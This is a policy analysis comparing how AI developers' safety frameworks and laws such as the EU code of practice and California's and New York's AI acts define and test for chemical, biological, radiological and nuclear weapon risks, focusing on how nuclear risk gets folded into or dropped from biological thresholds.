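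Another part of the new policy could still apply to a state's nuclear work. It covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as weapons development. In practice, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses this risk only through AI research, by asking whether the model has doubled the pace of Anthropic's own progress and whether it could replace the company's researchers. A model could fall short of both and still be useful to weapon engineers.

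It is unclear whether the NNSA partnership was still running in 2026. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to work with the agency on evaluations. The Opus 5 card, from July 2026, has no section on nuclear or radiological risk, as would be expected whether the partnership had ended or had continued outside the policy. The card's section on weapons evaluations does not indicate whether the nuclear classifier is still in use.

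### CB-1 and CB-2 in the 2026 system cards

CB-1 replaces the old lower threshold. It covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or getting, and then using, known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic added a condition that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which probably excludes most chemical attacks of the kind that plotters have carried out.

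CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, a model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing them. A well-funded team could then use the model in place of one of a few world-leading specialists. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the earlier wording was about assisting teams with moderate resources and expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification (*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). However, replacing an expert seems harder than assisting a team that already has one.

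In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy. It probably crossed CB-1, according to *Section 2* of a set of outside notes on its system card. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities. It judged that neither model reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding would have been harder to reconcile with a verdict of "not crossed" under the wording Anthropic had replaced a few weeks earlier.

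In July, Anthropic again assumed as a precaution that its new model, Claude Opus 5, crossed CB-1, and concluded that it did not cross CB-2. Anthropic ran only automated tests, without an uplift trial or expert red-teaming, because it did not consider Opus 5 more dangerous than Mythos 5. The model scored 80.2% and 87.2% on the two long virology tasks, both above the 80% threshold. It scored 59% on the virology questions with images, far above the experts' average. For 7 of 10 pathogens, it designed viable DNA fragments that evaded at least one screening method. Anthropic's lowest threshold for concern on this test is all 10.

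The tests for CB-2 used harmless stand-ins. In one, Opus 5 had to work out from a small set of measurements what makes certain RNA sequences perform well, and then design better ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 skilled people since 2018. Opus 5's average score was higher than three-quarters of theirs, both for predicting how sequences would perform and for designing new ones. In the other test, it predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly, and did better than a specialised protein model.

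On these automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. The judgment that it is the weaker model therefore rests on other evidence, mainly how it handles long projects. In one 24-hour project Anthropic describes, the task was to design 30 proteins that bind one target but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 fell short in both of its attempts, one of which ended with 17 unranked designs after the model gave up on distinguishing the two targets. Anthropic attributes such failures to excessive checking and a poor sense of what matters in a task. Further training might correct these habits, so they are less reassuring than a lack of biological knowledge would be.

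All five kinds of test that Anthropic lists for Opus 5 are biological. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming on chemical weapons, though it monitors for chemical risks and blocks the most dangerous chemical content that has no peaceful use. Chemical weapons are therefore treated roughly as nuclear weapons were in the Opus 4 card. The threshold's name includes them and a safeguard covers them, but Anthropic has published no test of what the model can do in that area.

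Later models have followed the same pattern. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities and released it with the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had used for Opus 5.

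## Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic each narrowed their threshold from all four kinds of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) to two, while Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, broadened its coverage. In May 2024 it set thresholds for biological weapons only. In February 2025 it replaced them with a single threshold for all four kinds, two months before OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its own. If the companies had been reacting to a shared discovery about AI and nuclear weapons, they would probably have moved in the same direction.

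### From biosecurity to CBRN

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk. Two of these levels concerned biology. A model would reach the first if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, and the second if it could help someone with a doctorate develop a new one capable of causing a very severe incident.

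Google reasoned that non-experts lacked access to many harmful biological agents because they did not know how harmful the agents could be or how to acquire and misuse them. A model can supply that knowledge but not fissile material, though Google did not make this comparison with nuclear weapons. It said only that its preliminary research suggested future models were most likely to pose risks in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

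Google had no threshold for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, but it was already testing its models for them and called these areas "potential candidates for inclusion". A year later, Anthropic, by contrast, had a threshold that covered four types of weapon, but its own tests covered only one.

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in one category. A model now reached the critical level if it could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Google chose its categories by much the same test as before, selecting areas where early research suggested severe harm was most likely. That test had produced a list without nuclear weapons nine months earlier, so it does not explain the change. The simplest explanation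 is that Google carried out the plan it had announced in 2024 and added the candidates to its list.

The new threshold covered more types of weapon but fewer attackers. In 2024, a separate threshold covered models that helped experts, such as virologists, design new pathogens. The 2025 version removed it, so such a model would count only if it also helped people with few resources. This is a considerable loss if AI helps experts most.

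The wording still fit biological weapons best. In a footnote, Google gave "a self-replicating CBRN agent" as an example of a way to cause mass casualties, and of the four kinds of weapon, only biological ones can replicate. Like Anthropic's old threshold, Google's covered nuclear weapons, but they could hardly ever have been the reason a model crossed it.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), developers were converging on a similar kind of threshold for biology, "non-expert uplift", meaning help that significantly cuts the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need. The forum's examples are specialised knowledge, troubleshooting and step-by-step instruction. Google in effect applied a threshold designed for biology to three other types of weapon.

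### What Google's security levels imply about attackers

Google also recommends how strongly developers should protect the weights of models at each level. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can strip out the safeguards. For the CBRN level, version 2.0 recommended the second level on RAND's security scale. Google accepted that a leak could be highly damaging, but argued that attackers with few resources were unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

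This argument fails for the attacker who matters most in the nuclear case, a government with fissile material and a weapons programme, because it may well have capable hackers too. If Google had been thinking of such a government, it would have had a reason to recommend stronger protection, as it did for models that could automate AI research. The modest security level is therefore evidence that Google designed its threshold with terrorists in mind rather than state nuclear programmes.

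Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the recommended security to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It also expanded the range of attackers it considers to those with low to medium resources. Both changes make the threshold stricter but still leave out well-funded states.

### Two levels of harm

The 2026 version instead places a model at the critical level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. This definition is unusually close to measuring the harm that AI adds, which is what a ranking of AI risks ought to measure. However, Google does not quantify "severe" or list the scenarios in the framework, so outsiders cannot calculate anything from the definition.

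When a combined category is measured by expected harm, its smaller members also have little effect on the total. In the invented example at the start of this reference, AI added 1,000 expected deaths a year from biological weapons, 5 from nuclear weapons and 2.5 from chemical ones. If Google added the three together, biological weapons would account for more than 99% of the total, and underestimating the nuclear figure tenfold would change the total by less than 5%. A combined threshold therefore gives a company little reason to measure nuclear risk carefully, unless it judges each scenario separately. It is unclear from the framework which method Google uses.

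Version 3.1 adds a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Most plausible chemical and radiological attacks seem to belong at this level, and a threshold designed for pandemics misses them. When a model reaches the tracked level, Google requires a review of the risk that remains after safeguards. At the critical level, it also requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards are good enough.

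The two levels sort weapons by scale of harm, which groups a nuclear bomb with a pandemic and a dirty bomb with a small chemical attack. Based on five criteria, including whether a risk can be measured, OpenAI instead paired biological weapons with chemical ones and nuclear weapons with radiological ones. Neither arrangement is wrong, but a company that sorts by scale cannot treat nuclear weapons as minor just because they are hard to study.

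Google has to find a way to show that its models are below the nuclear part of its threshold, a difficulty that OpenAI avoided by dropping its own nuclear threshold. Google's 2026 framework says that the company may involve governments where appropriate, but it does not discuss classified information or explain how a company could show this. Because the threshold still covers nuclear weapons, Google would at least have to respond if someone showed that a model had crossed it.

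### What the Gemini reports found

Google designs its tests to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. In 2024 it planned tests that would trigger an alert at least a sixfold increase in "effective compute", or three months of further training, before a model reached the critical level. Effective compute combines the size of a model, its training data and improvements in algorithms. Under version 2.0, an alert meant that a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. Google would then examine how close the model was and draw up a response, which could include delaying its release.

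Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* dates from 1 August 2025, when those rules applied. Deep Think triggered the CBRN alert, which the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes as a warning about chemical and biological risk. The alert did not mean that the model had reached the critical level, and it is not evidence that Google had found a nuclear danger.

Three months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described the category as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "information risks". If a company counts only the danger from information, weapons that are hard to make mainly because the material is hard to get will look less dangerous from the outset. This is a sensible way to judge a chatbot, but it may become less so as AI systems go beyond providing information and place orders, operate equipment or look for weaknesses in a supplier's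 security.

The latest assessment is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026. In its summary, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the CBRN critical level "for biological information risks". Google said it had added safeguards in response to the model's greater capabilities.

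Google could not rule out that Argon was "approaching" a biological threshold. That is a weaker finding than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have treated models as having reached a threshold when they could not rule it out. But the companies define their thresholds differently and use different tests, so Google's wording does not show that Argon has less knowledge of biology than rival models.

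Google's report assesses all four kinds of weapon in one chapter on CBRN risk, against both the critical and the tracked level, and includes a section on testing by outsiders. Its tests of how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks appear under the heading "Chemical & Biological Harm". The summary, where Google announces a possible danger, mentions only biology. This narrowing resembles what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, though Google never changed its threshold to match.

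The report is 217 pages long, and thezvi praised its length but complained that it gave no way to tell what many of the scores meant.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's four reasons

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. It assessed seven areas of risk in 18 models from other developers, 13 of which anyone can download. One of the areas is biological and chemical weapons, but none covers nuclear or radiological risks.

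The laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine use, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and red-zone models should not be developed or released until the risk is reduced. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it said that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling.

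Three experiments support this judgment. One tests troubleshooting of biology laboratory protocols, and the other two test hazardous knowledge of biology and of chemistry. Anthropic's recent system cards lack a separate published test for chemistry. The two knowledge tests also examine whether a model refuses inappropriate requests, which is different from whether it is able to help. The difference matters especially for models that people can download, because a user can often train the refusals away.

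The laboratory ranks biological threats above chemical ones because they are cost-effective, easy to conceal, virulent and able to disrupt society. It did not apply these criteria to nuclear weapons, but doing so would be a useful way to test whether its ranking could include them.

Nuclear weapons rank low on cost-effectiveness for anyone who has to start from nothing. Gupta and colleagues devised a scenario in which a nuclear smuggler had ten times the budget of the other attackers, even though he only had to obtain and move the material. A state that has already paid for its facilities can build one more weapon for much less, and each weapon can do enormous damage.

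Nuclear weapons are also hard to build in secret, because the plants that produce fissile material are large and inspectors look for them. An attacker who steals the material has less to hide, since they don't need a plant.

Strictly speaking, virulence is a property of pathogens, so it cannot be used to rank nuclear weapons, and it is not a neutral standard for chemical weapons either. If the word simply means deadliness, nuclear weapons rank near the top. They also rank near the top for disrupting society, and a radiological device could rank high on that measure even if it killed few people.

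Whether the four reasons justify ranking nuclear weapons low therefore depends on how one combines them. If a weapon has to do well on all four, nuclear weapons fail, at least for terrorists, because they are expensive and hard to conceal. If doing very well on two can make up for doing poorly on the others, nuclear weapons could rank as high as biological ones or higher. A low nuclear ranking requires a further argument that cost and concealment determine what attackers can do.

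None of the four mentions AI either. They would have led to the same ranking before language models existed, so they explain why an attacker might prefer a pathogen, but not why a model would help him more with a pathogen than with another weapon. That preference also doesn't match the record of past plotters, who chose chemicals far more often than pathogens.

### Amazon, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

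Amazon's approach fits the evidence best because it assesses each weapon separately. In the company's study, Gupta and colleagues also separated technical help from operational help, such as avoiding the police. This distinction was useful in the chemical assessment, where the model gave no technical uplift but its operational help in revising plans came close to the threshold. They argue that technical uplift matters more for chemical and biological weapons, and operational uplift more for nuclear smuggling. A test of scientific knowledge alone would therefore miss the kind of help they consider more important for nuclear smuggling.

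Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and OpenAI adopted the same scope for weapons two months later. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 post, *Scaling how we build and test our most advanced AI*, for Meta's current framework and list it among thresholds "across the CBRN risk space". That phrase doesn't establish that Meta has added nuclear weapons, because the same list includes Google's announcement of May 2024, when Google's only weapons thresholds were biological. Four of Meta's Llama models were among the 18 models that Shanghai AI Laboratory selected for evaluation.

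Elon Musk's company xAI groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the label CBRN. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) divided severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, and its section on dual-use capabilities included tests of biological and chemical knowledge. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) likewise assessed the model's capabilities separately, under headings for CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Assessing capabilities separately distinguishes what a model can do from what it will agree to do, which the Shanghai knowledge tests do not. But the single CBRN heading again leaves it unclear how the four types of weapon rank against each other.

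METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of 12 companies, including Microsoft, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twenty companies had promised to publish such a policy.

The table below summarizes how each developer's framework or report treats these threats as of the date shown. "As CBRN" means the developer groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading, and a dash marks a point that is unclear from the documents discussed here.

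| Developer | Weapons named in the framework | Weapons with a threshold | Weapons with published tests | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All four | Chemical, biological | Mainly biological; some radiological and nuclear testing of o1 in 2024 | Framework April 2025, latest tests September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological | Biological | Policy February 2026, tests July 2026 |
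| Google DeepMind | All four, as CBRN | All four, as CBRN | Reported as CBRN; the main finding names only biological | Framework April 2026, tests October 2026 |
| Amazon | All four, as CBRN | All four, as CBRN | All four, separately | Tests 2026 |
| Meta | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological | — | Framework February 2025, since replaced |
| xAI | All four, as CBRN | — | Biological and chemical in 2025; reported as CBRN in 2026 | Tests August 2025 and April 2026 |
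| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological | Chemical, biological | Report July 2025 |

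## Laws that list the four kinds of weapon together

The main legal texts on advanced AI name all four kinds of CBRN weapon together, mostly without ranking them. A developer, by contrast, can drop nuclear weapons from its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Lawmakers have little need for a ranking because they have to decide which risks are serious enough to justify a duty, and any of the four can be. They also see little of the classified evidence, and they want rules that outlast the current models. Developers that rank biological threats first must comply with these texts, but they can mostly keep that ranking.

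### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, October 2023) came closer to a ranking than the laws that followed it. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its first example was making it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

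This definition treated the four weapons alike, but the reporting rules did not. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²³ = 1,000

The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about 11.6 days to reach the general threshold and 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

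The lower number amounts to a ranking, because the government wanted to hear about biological models at a much earlier stage than other models. But it does not mean that anyone thought biology was a thousand times as dangerous. Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and a specialised model needs less of it to become good at one subject. Suppose that 0.1% of a general model's training went into biology. At the general threshold, the model would have used

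0.001 × 10²⁶ = 10²³

operations on biology, exactly the threshold for a specialised model. Someone who considered these two models equally worrying could have chosen the same pair of numbers. The 0.1% is invented, and the order contains no derivation of either threshold.

The lower number is even weaker evidence about nuclear risk. A model trained only on chemistry or reactor physics had the same threshold as a chatbot, so the thresholds ranked biology first and everything else equally. The drafters may have thought nuclear models posed little danger. They may also have seen no nuclear counterpart to biology's public sequence data.

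Other parts of the order also gave biological weapons more attention. The section that commissioned the Department of Homeland Security's report had "a particular focus on biological weapons", and it ordered a National Academies study of biosecurity and new standards for screening DNA orders. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model helped non-state groups with biological weapons. That interim rule did not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

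The order covered nuclear weapons in a separate provision, which directed the Energy Department to develop tools for detecting AI outputs that might pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological or chemical threats, among others. Companies therefore had to report their biological tests, while the government did much of the nuclear testing itself. Neither list named radiological weapons.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some tasks in the later Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's, but the later order's cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary oversight of advanced models without introducing licensing.

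### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The chapter specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must assess all four, whatever other risks they identify.

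The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks, and every stage from design and acquisition to use. It includes AI that lowers the barriers for malicious actors and AI that increases the damage they could do. The wording on increased damage could apply to a government that already has nuclear weapons, a case most company thresholds would not cover.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must develop scenarios for how the harm could happen, gather outside evidence and test the model with state-of-the-art methods. It then estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words. It must also define measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with a safety margin. Independent specialists normally have to test the model too. The signatory must report the results to the AI Office,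 the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test.

The code's duties apply to each systemic risk, and CBRN counts as one risk, so signatories do not have to repeat them for each weapon. A single set of tiers is enough, even if every tier describes biological abilities. If the code listed nuclear weapons separately, each signatory would need a measurable nuclear tier, because the code allows other criteria only for risks that are not on its list.

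A regulator could still object to an assessment that covered only biology, because the number and detail of the scenarios must be "appropriate" for the risk. Under the principle of proportionality in the code's preamble, a developer could argue that the scarcity of fissile material justifies only a brief look at nuclear weapons. But the preamble also includes the precautionary principle, which supports a closer look because it matters most where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and the public evidence on AI and nuclear weapons is that limited.

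Under the code, secrecy does not fully excuse developers from testing their models for nuclear risks. Its examples of suitable methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which would test a model on stand-ins for secret information. The code also allows developers to redact parts of their report when national security laws require it.

The code's exemptions create another gap. A developer can skip outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one for the same risk. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and the developer must foresee no materially different scenario and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. If all the CBRN benchmarks are biological, a model that has improved only at nuclear engineering could meet the benchmark condition, and the developer is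 unlikely to know of a difference in nuclear ability that it has never measured.

#### What the Commission can enforce

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which applies to developers whether or not they sign the code. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but a developer that opts out of a chapter can't do so for the duties that chapter covers. Following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

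The Commission has no separate nuclear duty to enforce. If it thought a developer had neglected nuclear weapons, it would have to argue that the developer's assessment of CBRN risk as a whole was inadequate. In its press release on the code, as quoted by ASIS International, the Commission gave lower barriers to "chemical or biological weapons" as an example of systemic risk but left out radiological and nuclear weapons.

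### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. The act concerns "catastrophic risk", which a State Assembly committee analysis describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The model must also have done one of several things, the first of which is giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of any of the four kinds of weapon. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the harm threshold and the weapons clause as alternatives, but the bill's wording requires both.

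Under the act, an attack that kills or seriously injures 51 people meets the same harm threshold as a pandemic that kills millions. The threshold therefore does not reflect the difference in scale, which is the main reason companies give for ranking biological weapons above chemical ones.

The weapons clause also depends on the quality of the help, while company thresholds mostly depend on how much the help adds, so the two standards can rank the weapons differently. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated the biological material as expert-level less often than the material on the other three weapons. Biology comes last by that measure alone, but the act also requires the help to contribute materially to the harm.

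The California clause's phrase "creation or release" suits a pathogen or a gas better than a nuclear weapon. Unlike the European code and the Biden order, the clause doesn't mention acquisition, the hardest step for a nuclear terrorist. A court might treat getting fissile material as part of creating the weapon, but the wording is unclear on this point.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers covered by the act must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. None of these duties requires a separate test for each kind of weapon.

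New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has nearly the same definition. When Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, its harm threshold was 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise adopted much of California's wording.

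The amendments to New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, set the threshold at "more than fifty people" killed or seriously injured, or property losses above one billion dollars. The weapons clause matches California's word for word. The lower number matters mainly for chemical and radiological attacks, since a pandemic or a nuclear explosion in a city would pass either threshold. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

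| | Order 14110 | EU code | California act | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | In force | Takes effect January 2027 |
| General computing threshold (operations) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Lower threshold for biological models | 10²³ | None | None | None |
| Harm threshold | No figure | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
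| Acquisition named in the weapons clause | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Large developers in New York will have to publish and follow safety plans. The plans must cover how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, according to the sponsor's statement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that a developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework. Because these rules hold developers to their own promises, one that promised nuclear tests and never ran them could be in violation, while one that openly planned to test only biology, and did so, might not be. Careful lawyers may therefore advise against promising nuclear tests at all.

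### One category or four

The best argument for listing the four kinds of weapon together in law is that a company cannot drop one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both removed nuclear weapons from their own thresholds, but neither can remove them from the European list or the American statutes. The laws have had some effect, since OpenAI put all four weapons back under one heading in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules. A broad category can also cover unexpected risks. Few people had tested for radiological risk before Gupta and colleagues found a warning sign of it, and a law limited to biological and chemical weapons would not have covered it.

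A developer can, however, meet a duty that covers all four kinds of weapon with evidence about only one. If it tests only for biological risks and finds little danger, the whole category looks safe. If it finds serious danger, it adds safeguards mostly against biological misuse, and a filter designed to catch questions about pathogens may miss questions about warheads.

OpenAI's framework names nuclear weapons, as the law does, but sets no nuclear threshold, apparently because so much of the necessary information is classified. Yet it sets three tiers for loss of control, even though OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory and likely to change. Loss of control is a separate item on the European list, so signatories must define tiers for it. Nuclear weapons are only part of an item, and the biological tiers already meet the requirement for that item. The comparison suggests that listing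 a risk separately makes a developer commit to at least tentative tiers, though it involves only one company, and secrecy is a harder obstacle than immature science.

OpenAI also copied the European definition of CBRN risk almost exactly, but changed "includes" to "such as". In the code, the risk "includes" lowering barriers and increasing impact, and under the glossary, anything introduced by that word is a minimum. OpenAI's wording makes these two items only examples, though this may just be loose drafting.

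Legal compliance cannot be the only reason assessments narrow CBRN to biology, because researchers with no such legal duties do the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists CBRN as one of six catastrophic risks and, for that category, traces how a biological weapon might lead to mass casualties. Biology is the example with the most literature, so people who need one example choose it.

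Published documents may also understate what developers test. Under the code, developers give the AI Office the full report but publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A summary that names only biology, like the one in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, can therefore omit other areas the developer tested.

The AI Office could keep the single category and still find out whether anyone had examined each weapon. Signatories must interpret the safety chapter in line with the office's guidance, which could ask for at least one scenario per weapon and a statement of who tested it, or why nobody did. For nuclear weapons, signatories might often answer that an American agency had done the testing and that American law kept the results out of the report.
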